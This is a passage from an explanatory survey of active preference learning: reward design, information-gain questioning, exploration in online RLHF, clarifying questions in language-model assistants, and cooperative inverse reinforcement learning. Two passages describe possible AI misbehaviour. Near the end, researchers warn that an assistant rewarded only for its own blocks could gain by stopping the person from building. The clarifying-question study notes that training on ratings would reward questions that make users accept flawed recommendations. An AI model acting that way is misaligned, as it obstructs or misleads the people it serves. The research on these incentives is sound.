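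In their example, Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts by penalising price, sees the program pick a $6 flight with a layover, and adds a penalty for layovers. The program now picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys her one the next time she flies.

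An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, given that she checked it only on the flights in front of her. But her final version reveals only that the $7 flight was best. Mindermann and colleagues instead have the program offer Alice a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. One set contains a function that would buy the $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the second reveals how much she dislikes flying at night. The program picks each set by information gain, and models her as more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behaviour she values:

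P(w | r, set) ∝ exp(β × the true reward r of the behaviour that w produces)

Offering few options at a time helps because a series of small choices can reveal someone's whole ranking, while picking the best of 10,000 reward functions reveals only the top choice. In simulations, after as few as five questions, small sets the program picked at random led to better decisions in new environments than one choice from the full list. Sets it picked by information gain did better still. Mindermann and colleagues also tried asking Alice to adjust the weights of a few features while the program held the others fixed. This worked well even when she adjusted only one.

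One of their tests exposes a weakness in information gain. The simulated designer's true reward function depended on combinations of features, but the program assumed it was a simple weighted sum. The program's uncertainty fell as it received answers, yet it kept making bad choices in new environments. A program that used its own entropy to measure progress would have stopped asking questions while its estimate of the reward function was still wrong.

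Mindermann and colleagues tested this only in simulations, which assumed that people answer just as accurately when they have more options to compare.

### Demonstrations before questions

DemPref's robot watches demonstrations before it asks any questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order gives at least as much information as asking first. A demonstration provides the same evidence whenever it comes, but questions asked afterward can target what it left unclear. The proof is straightforward for a single question. For a series, Bıyık and colleagues assume that choosing the best question each time also produces the best series, though they note that this isn't guaranteed when questions are chosen by information gain.

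In simulation, with one demonstration and ten questions, the robot learned a simulated person's weights as accurately as it did with no demonstration and 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 in an arm-reaching task. The order mattered less. In a separate test, watching first consistently worked better than asking first, but only slightly.

In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot did worse with three demonstrations than with one, because the three made it confident in the wrong weights. In a study with 15 people, many struggled to steer a real robot arm from a keyboard, and a robot that learned from five of their demonstrations sometimes didn't even reach for its goal. Participants preferred the robot that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions, but they didn't find it significantly easier to train, and several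 complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for it to generate each question.

Merker and colleagues address the misplaced confidence. If someone's demonstrations neglect a feature, a standard learner uses its first questions to correct its wrong conclusions about that feature. Their robot first diagnoses which features the demonstrations covered well. It keeps what it learned about those, discards what it learned about relevant features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant objects have weights near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then leads it to ask about the neglected features.

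In simulation, this raised the robot's reward by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest increase was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. But the method depends on a correct diagnosis. When the robot wrongly concluded that the person had neglected a feature, it discarded good evidence and performed worse at first than it needed to.

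### When to stop

Bıyık and colleagues use the same stopping rule in both papers. Each query Q has a cost c(Q), and the robot stops when even the best query's information gain is below its cost. They prove that stopping is then optimal, but only compared with asking some fixed number of further questions. A robot that decides after each answer whether to continue can do better, for the same reason that one-step lookahead stopped too early in the desk example.

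Suppose a robot considers a hypothesis 20 per cent likely and can ask about it repeatedly, with each answer independently right 90 per cent of the time. The first question yields 0.358 bits of information on average, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.36 bits, a robot following the rule would not ask it. But if the robot asked once, and asked again only if the first answer supported the hypothesis, it would gain about 0.02 bits on average after subtracting the penalties.

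Choosing the cost function is a bigger problem in practice. Information gain is measured in bits, while answering takes the person time and effort, and there is no set way to convert between them. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned a constant in the cost function so that the questions ended when learning levelled off. They could see when that happened because they knew the simulated people's true weights, but with a real person the designer would have to guess. Value of information avoids some of the difficulty by expressing the benefit of a question as reward.

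### What has improved since

These early systems mostly learned a handful of weights. Neural networks have thousands or more, so keeping a belief about all of them takes a lot of computation. A common substitute is to train several networks separately and use the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) instead tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in the space of the network's weights, and updates the belief after each answer without retraining on the earlier ones.

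With 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, their method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives, and ran about five times faster than training several networks. They also compared information gain, disagreement and entropy as scores for choosing questions. Only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods.

Better predictions didn't produce better behaviour, though. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods that actively chose their questions performed about equally well. Most of the answers were synthetic, and when Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well. They attribute this to people wanting different things.

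Information gain may also stop being the best way to choose questions when outcomes have many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many questions a simulated system needed to reduce its error rate in predicting preferences to 10 per cent. Choosing questions at random took 958, information gain took 563, and a score that favours cases near the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes took 413. According to the paper, this is because information gain can favour unfamiliar regions where the hypotheses disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

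Another approach is to improve the candidate questions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) has the robot choose the surroundings as well as the two trajectories, much as Amin and Singh's learner chose its mazes. With ten simulated users, errors in the learned reward were 84 per cent lower than the best alternative's on a grid task and 97 per cent lower on a street-map task. The accuracy of the resulting policies rose by only five points on the grid task and one point on the street-map task, partly because accuracy on the maps was already about 90 per cent before the first question.

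### The person answering

Asking someone whether a robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is pointless if they can't see the difference. *DAPPER* (2025) tested real people and found that they couldn't distinguish about 60 per cent of the most similar pairs. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and once the pairs differed enough, they made no mistakes. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports that choosing clearer pairs made people's answers more accurate.

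Asking people for a reason may also help. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways of driving and asked which they preferred and which feature mattered most. In a small pilot, the estimated reliability β of the comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, this raises the chance of choosing the better one from 83 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from the choice of pairs, because the method picked ones that differed in only a few features.

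Information gain avoids near-ties at first, but its questions get harder to answer as the robot learns. Early on, the hypotheses predict very different answers, so the robot can find pairs where it is unsure of the answer but any given person would be certain. Later, the remaining hypotheses nearly agree, and any pair on which they still differ is likely to be a close call for the person too. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also points out that the most informative options near the end can be ones the person finds mediocre, so someone who has answered every question sees no sign that the robot has improved.

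Strongly contrasting options can be a problem because one of them may be something nobody should do. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because it would be unsafe to run arbitrary ones on a real arm. They note that a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour, and that reward models trained on such data overrate behaviour that people would reject.

In their study, 12 people taught a simulated coffee-carrying arm with and without the corrected belief, and with and without a sentence naming the feature the robot was unsure about. Both additions significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, which it would normally have to work out. People's rankings of the four combinations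 didn't differ significantly, and some disliked having to focus on a single feature. The simulations support this objection, because people who followed such an explanation told the robot nothing about how to balance that feature against the others, and its performance sometimes declined as it asked more questions.

People also draw conclusions from an agent's questions about what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question might compare a low movement that stacks them correctly with a high one that doesn't stack them. Anyone watching would reasonably conclude that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

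Habibian and colleagues model what an observer would infer. They summarise the robot's belief as z, which contains the features of the behaviour it expects to perform and how unsure it is about each. They assume that people expect the average and the spread of the features in a question to match z. The robot then picks the question that maximises

information gain + λ × (the observer's belief in the true z)

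where λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping the person informed. As it runs out of things to learn, the first term shrinks towards zero and its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows. In simulations with λ = 1, the combined score taught the robot as quickly as information gain alone, while information gain alone told people no more about the robot's progress than random questions did.

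Fifty people watched online as the robot asked questions chosen only to reveal its belief, and they correctly inferred what it did and didn't know. Ten others taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task from each method. They found the combined method's questions easier and more revealing, but saw no significant difference in how well the robot behaved in the end.

In a follow-up with ten new people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot asked purely informative questions, people were unsure whether it had learned anything, even the preferences it had learned. When it used the combined method, they correctly identified the cup as the problem. In a second task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. People teaching the robot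 that used the combined method stopped after about six. Those teaching the robot that asked purely informative questions never felt confident enough to stop, and answered all twelve.

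## How language models are made to explore human preferences

Developers can have a language model explore people's preferences during training or in conversation. In training, they can choose which of its responses to show annotators, who are usually paid to compare them. In conversation, the model can ask the user a question before it answers, but the user then has the extra work of replying.

### Comparing responses during training

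In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons from the starting model and then train on them. Online RLHF goes back to people as the model changes. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Developers fit a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. They train the language model to score highly on that reward model, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before RLHF.
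3. The updated model writes several responses to new prompts, people say which they prefer, and their answers join the data for the next round.

The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. (This β has nothing to do with the β that measures how reliably people choose.) For a reward function r, the best policy under this penalty gives each response y the probability

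π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is small, reward dominates. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best values for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, were around 0.01 to 0.02.

Standard online RLHF explores passively, relying on the randomness of the model's own sampling to produce something new. Suppose the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the best response to a prompt each time it tries. If people compare two responses at a time, that response will appear about once in every 500 comparisons on that prompt, and a training run may use each prompt only once. People can't choose the response until it appears. The reward model might still learn from other prompts that people like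 responses of that sort, but passive sampling doesn't ensure this. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the number of samples passive exploration needs can grow exponentially with 1/β.

### Choosing the pair

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses people compare. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, and each scores the responses separately to predict which of two a person would prefer. The algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions vary most.

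If two responses say the same thing, every network should put the odds near 50:50. The predictions then hardly vary, so the pair gets a low score, which it would not under volume removal. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

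The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on a nine-billion-parameter version of the Gemma language model. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to do as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that tenfold reduction. The algorithm also updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, and online training with randomly chosen pairs already did much better than offline RLHF. Earlier online methods tended to collapse partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

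In the experiment, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated all the human choices using the Bradley–Terry rule. The learner's choice model therefore had exactly the right form, and all the answers reflected a single set of preferences. Zhou and Biyik found that real crowds are harder to learn from. Asghari and colleagues project that their learner would do as well with a million comparisons as offline RLHF would with a billion. Their experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline RLHF curve by a factor of 5,000, and I wouldn't put much weight on it.

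Thompson sampling is another way to pick the pair of responses. It never chooses an action only for the information it would give, but that doesn't matter here because people label every pair anyway. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applied Thompson sampling to language models and reported that it needed less feedback than existing methods.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over only the last layer of the reward model, about 512 numbers. The method draws scores for the candidate responses from this distribution and picks the top scorer for comparison. The other response is either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain, and a single setting blends the two rules. After 1,400 comparisons,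 the reward model trained with the best blend correctly predicted 59.7 per cent of unseen preferences, against 56.1 per cent with random pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. After 3,500 comparisons, the best blend reached 63.5 per cent and random pairs 54.9, from one run each. This is weak evidence about the systems people use, because the language model had only 70 million parameters and another model, not a person, labelled the preferences.

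### A bonus that changes nothing

Li and colleagues consider most methods that track uncertainty explicitly too expensive for large language models, although the networks that Asghari and colleagues attached added less than 5 per cent to the model's parameters. A cheaper approach is to be optimistic about uncertain responses. Three recent methods, called VPO, XPO and SELM, build on this idea. In its basic form, the reward model minimises

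error in fitting the comparisons − κ × max over π of [expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference]

The part after κ is the best score any policy could achieve if the reward function were true. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus should therefore favour the one with the highest achievable score. The language model would then try whatever looked promising, and people's answers would correct it if it was wrong.

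Li and colleagues prove that under the KL penalty this bonus has no effect on what the model learns to do. Substituting the formula for the best policy gives a best achievable score of β·log Z. Adding a constant to the reward of every response raises that score by the same constant but changes neither the policy nor any predicted comparison, because both depend only on differences between rewards. The reward model can therefore increase the bonus without limit by raising all its scores together. With several other measures of divergence the result is worse, because the bonus favours responses that the reference model already produces often.

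The published methods did better than this in practice because they used approximations that changed the bonus. Li and colleagues replace the bonus with the General Exploratory Bonus, which adds a term to the reward to offset the pull of the reference model. In one version, this in effect penalises the language model for giving high probability to responses that people rejected, which leaves more probability for less common ones. It requires no extra sampling. However, it uses rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, and many responses are rare because they are bad, so the comparisons and the KL penalty still have to keep the model away from nonsense.

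The gains on ordinary prompts were small. Li and colleagues measured how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from. For a Llama model, the rate was 73.1 per cent without a bonus and between 74.3 and 75.0 per cent with three versions of their bonus. For a Mistral model, it was 78.4 per cent without a bonus and between 79.7 and 81.0 per cent with one. A reward model supplied the labels. When GPT-4 judged the Llama model on a separate set of prompts, one of the three versions did slightly worse than training without a bonus.

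Exploration helped more where good responses were hard to find. The researchers trained a model on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve within two attempts. With the bonus, the trained model solved 28 to 29 per cent of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, when it had sixteen attempts at each, compared with 23 per cent without the bonus. A program checked these answers, so the experiment shows that the bonus can help a model find rare correct solutions, but not that it can help a model find rare responses people would like.

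### Comparing the wrong responses

VPO handles the constant by measuring rewards relative to a calibration policy, a fixed way of choosing responses that serves as the zero point. Li and Yan show that the method can then select the wrong pairs of responses for people to compare.

In one example, the only possible responses are A, which is worth 1, and B and C, which are worth 0. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current model, which starts out choosing evenly, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that A is missing from the first pair. If so, the reward model has no evidence about A. VPO's bonus is largest when the current policy looks much better than the calibration policy. Because the calibration policy mostly picks A, the easiest way to increase the bonus is to give A the lowest possible score. The model then almost never produces A, so people keep comparing B with C, which provides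 no evidence about how either compares with A.

Li and Yan prove that the model has at least a 16 per cent chance of staying at least half a point below the best achievable score for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the method allows. If r_max is 20 times β, that is about 240 million rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from the fixed reference model may not solve this problem, because if the reference model is poor, the new response nearly always wins. People might confirm thousands of times that B and C are both better than A without revealing which of B and C is better. Li and Yan give a second example of this, though they prove a much smaller loss there.

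Their own method compares a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, and uses the latest policy as the new zero point. The opponent improves along with the model, so the comparisons stay informative. They measure its performance by regret, the total shortfall from the best achievable score over T rounds, and prove that regret grows no faster than about

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

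multiplied by powers of the other quantities in the problem. When β is close to 0 this is roughly the square root of T, or 1,000 after a million rounds if the multipliers are ignored. When β is 1, it is T^(2/3), or 10,000. In both cases the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Earlier guarantees had the square root of T for every β, but with a multiplier that could grow exponentially with r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing this multiplier always requires a slower rate in T.

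The theorem covers a single prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and its bound grows with the length of that list. For text, the list is extremely long, so the theorem is more useful as an argument for a way of choosing pairs than as a prediction about a real training run. Li and Yan ran no experiments.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of forming pairs in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Drawing both responses from the current model, as VPO does, worked better than pairing the previous model with the original reference. Its win rate was 92.5 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent, and its gap in average reward was larger. This is some indirect evidence for the warning about a fixed reference, but they didn't test the pairing that Li and Yan recommend.

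The bonus in Zhang and colleagues' method depends on which comparisons people have already made. The method represents the difference between two responses as a vector ψ, taken from the language model's internal activations, and computes

uncertainty = γ·√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

where γ sets the scale and V accumulates the vectors from past comparisons. If people had already compared many short answers with long ones, for example, another pair that differed mainly in length would earn little bonus. After three rounds of training, the model won 74.1 per cent of comparisons on prompts like those in training, against 72.5 per cent with no bonus and 73.2 with the best rival. A reward model again supplied the labels, and the lead over the rival was not much larger than the variation between runs.

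### When asking beats guessing

Better comparisons don't necessarily teach a model to ask questions. In these methods, people compare single responses, but a clarifying question helps only in the next turn. An annotator who sees a question beside a complete answer may well prefer the answer, even if it is based on a guess. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

Developers can tell a model to ask when it is unsure, or train it to. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a separate questioner that steps in when an agent's tool call fails because the request left something out. A question earns more credit the more the exchange raises the model's probability for the user's true goal, for example from 0.3 to 0.8. Unlike ordinary information gain, this score requires knowing the user's true goal, so it suits constructed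 training tasks better than live conversations.

The value-of-information method that Dong and colleagues tested needs no training. It considers only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as yes or no, and the model makes a new estimate of what the user wants after each imagined answer instead of applying Bayes' rule. The method gave more consistent results than telling the model to ask when needed. A confidence threshold, below which the model keeps asking, could work nearly as well, but the best threshold varied. With Gemini in the guessing game, it was 0.9 when each question carried a penalty of 0.01 and 0.5 when the penalty was 0.10. At the higher penalty, the tuned threshold beat the value-of-information method by 2.28 to 1.38. These were benchmark tests with no live users.

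Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how easily the user can correct a wrong guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a table for Friday, and the assistant is 70 per cent sure they mean this Friday rather than next. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If the booking is final, guessing is worth 7 on average and asking is worth 9. If the user can fix a mistake, and doing so subtracts 2, guessing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so the assistant should book without asking. In the paper's tests, this approach completed more tasks, matched preferences better and asked fewer questions than choosing questions by information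 gain.

The calculation for the correctable booking assumes that the user notices the mistake.

### How often assistants ask

Until recently, most assistants hardly ever asked clarifying questions. The models tested in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, averaged 24.2 per cent on this behaviour. Twelve older models scored under 10 per cent, while the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. One older Claude model scored 67 per cent, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the query, such as a word limit.

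Models also differ in how often they ask questions and what they ask about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents long office tasks and let them decide whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. GPT-5.2 tended to ask specific questions, such as which quarter's data to use, while Claude tended to ask broader ones, such as what format the user wanted. Most first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the task, when the agent may already have done work that the answer makes useless.

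A model can ask many questions without asking much about what the user wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave three open models the same prompt about a person whose goals a robot had misunderstood. On average, Gemma asked two questions, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions were about how the existing plan fitted the person's goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's were only about the goals.

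In real use, the coding agent Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, according to Cosmic, a software company that summarised data from Anthropic. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* reports that Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 per cent, and to clarify a vague request in only 13 per cent. The lower rate of interruptions doesn't show that Claude asks often enough, because new users approve each step individually and so rarely need to interrupt, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* explains.

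### Whether users are better served

Clarifying questions can work well for people who know what they need but phrase it loosely. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied healthcare professionals who used a language model to turn ordinary questions into database queries. The system asked for clarification 24.8 per cent of the time when the professionals wrote their own questions, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the researchers or the system had worded the questions. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 40 settled the ambiguity, 36 of them in one round. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) also studied real users, comparing a health assistant that asks for context with an ordinary one. Later researchers cite it as evidence that such questions make answers feel more relevant.

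Questions annoy people when they are unnecessary or miss the point. *ECLAIR* (2025) describes a system that adds clarifying questions to specialised assistants. Some users typed only keywords, as they would into a search engine, and inferring what they meant often served them better than asking. The paper concludes that the system should ask only when it has to, and describes plans to make it more conservative about asking.

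Clarifying questions can have a hidden drawback even when people like them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half answered none. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For instance, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, then receive a plan that let them do so but had the lock arriving in two weeks.

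| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations where people asked for a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Only 17 per cent of people agreed that answering the questions was extra effort, although the researchers had screened them for quality and offered just two answers to each. People who answered the questions also felt better understood. But acceptance rose by 15 points for correct recommendations and 13 for flawed ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept a recommendation without making them much better at telling good ones from bad.

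Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because without questions the assistant chose at random between options that suited different tastes, which gave people more reason to ask for changes. But that doesn't justify accepting a lock that arrives too late. Among people who answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a recommendation whose flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the flaw was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have discussed something, they may regard it as settled. Seeing their own preference reflected in the text could have the same effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Participants also didn't have to live with the apartment or the lock, and they might check more carefully if they did.

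An assistant that guesses and relies on users to correct it needs an estimate of how often they will notice a mistake. In these results, even without clarifying questions, people pointed out the flaw in only 38 per cent of flawed recommendations. If the same were true of wrong restaurant bookings, guessing would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.38 × 8, or about 7.9, and asking, worth 9, would again be better.

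Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants check their answers most carefully on the points they asked the user about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there. They haven't tested this proposal. Ratings alone wouldn't reveal these mistakes, because people who answered questions were more satisfied even though two of every three recommendations they received were wrong. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward it for asking questions, whether or not it used the answers well.

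## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and deference to people

In an assistance game, the person and the agent earn the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. Asking a question is worthwhile only if it leads to something the person values more, so the game needs no separate target for good questions. By contrast, developers who train an assistant on users' ratings have to hope that the questions users like are also the ones that help them.

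*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this model, known as CIRL. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective, describes a naive plan that people were discussing at the time, which was to infer human values from a vast record of behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning this way. First, a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own might want coffee for itself instead of making it for the person. Second, ordinary methods assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but someone who makes coffee efficiently may be a poor teacher. A better teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

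### The game and its solution

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players. In each state s, the person chooses an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and the next state depends on both. The game adds:

- the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the person wants
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- starting probabilities for s and θ, which both players know.

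Only the person sees θ at the start. At each step, the person and the robot both act and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of R.

Finding the best pair looks extremely hard, because the players know different things and each must consider how the other will interpret its actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips otherwise". The person applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action, knows which values of θ would have produced it, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ.

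This turns a two-player game into a problem for a single planner, which can plan over states and beliefs as the tidying robot did. The robot also doesn't have to remember the whole history, because it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and its belief about θ.

The calculation can still be very large. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 3^10, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. The solution also describes the best that the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ, but a person who buys a robot has made no such agreement with it.

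### Teaching without a reward for teaching

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. At first, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

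Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this takes two staples to mean that θ could be anything below 0.5. Since it will learn nothing more before it acts, its best choice is to treat θ as the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If θ is really 0.49, that is a mistake, and the person can prevent it:

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
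|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gets 4.1 more from the robot. Making one of each gives a total of 51 for any θ, making two paperclips gives 2θ + 90θ = 92θ, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The robot's best responses stay the same when the person follows this policy, so neither can gain by changing policy.

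Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69. But even telling the robot θ directly would add only 0.28, so a single choice between three actions conveys nearly all the useful information about θ.

Teaching made a larger difference in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each run, and the robot then steered itself using the reward function it had inferred. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Over 500 random reward functions with three features, instruction cut the robot's regret from 11.3 to 0.2. With ten features, regret fell from 16.1 to 4.3. The robot had mainly learned the parts of the reward function that affected where it should go, so its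 overall estimate was still nearly as inaccurate as with the expert demonstrator.

The person gets no separate reward for teaching, nor does the robot for learning. They do so because a more accurate belief about R helps the robot earn more reward for both of them later. If the robot can ask questions, it asks for the same reason. A question reduces their shared reward only if R includes the person's time and effort.

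### One policy for learning and acting

In most reward learning, one part of the system learns a reward function from feedback, and another part then acts on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Freire and colleagues argue for a single policy that does both, so that the agent can consider what it will learn later when it decides what to do now.

Suppose someone will be home at 6:00 and wants either soup or curry by 6:30. Both dishes need chopped onions, which take the robot 20 minutes, and the rest of the cooking takes 25. A robot that has to learn the reward function before it acts would ask at 6:00 and serve dinner at 6:45. If it guessed instead, it might cook the wrong dish. A robot that plans ahead for the answer chops the onions beforehand, asks at 6:00 and serves dinner at 6:25.

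Shah and colleagues also show that once the person's policy is fixed, finding the best policy for the assistant is a planning problem for one agent. Until recently, researchers had solved such problems only for tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the finished house, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, whoever does it, and an incorrect move loses one.

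PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, struggled with this game. Early in training, the assistant knew so little about the house that most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The network also learns to choose the actions that the search favours. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated person on houses the assistants hadn't seen before:

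| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during use.

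Among other changes with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This made training easier, but the assistant and the person no longer shared a reward. The team warns that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building, so that it could place the blocks instead.

The choice of simulated person mattered as much as the algorithm. Real people working alone completed 42 per cent of a house in five minutes. Simulated people that only maximised reward, including one with noise that approximated the Boltzmann rule, completed 96 or 97 per cent. They predicted real people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them performed worst. Models that imitated recordings of five real players predicted individual actions well but completed at most 18 per cent in five minutes, because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose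 a model that combined imitation with search, which completed 44 per cent.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it removed similar blocks after they had removed one or two misplaced ones.

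Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train an RLHF assistant, because they thought people would find it too hard to judge single steps, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. The Minecraft assistant had no way to ask questions, so it learned only by watching.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how language models could play the same game. One model would act as a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge the outcome against the task description. An assistant that persuaded the simulated user to accept a smart lock that arrived a week late would still get a low score, because the task description would include the deadline. They haven't tested this plan, and it would need a simulated user that behaves like real users, which was hard to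 achieve even when the task was placing blocks.

### When the person and the assistant both have to learn

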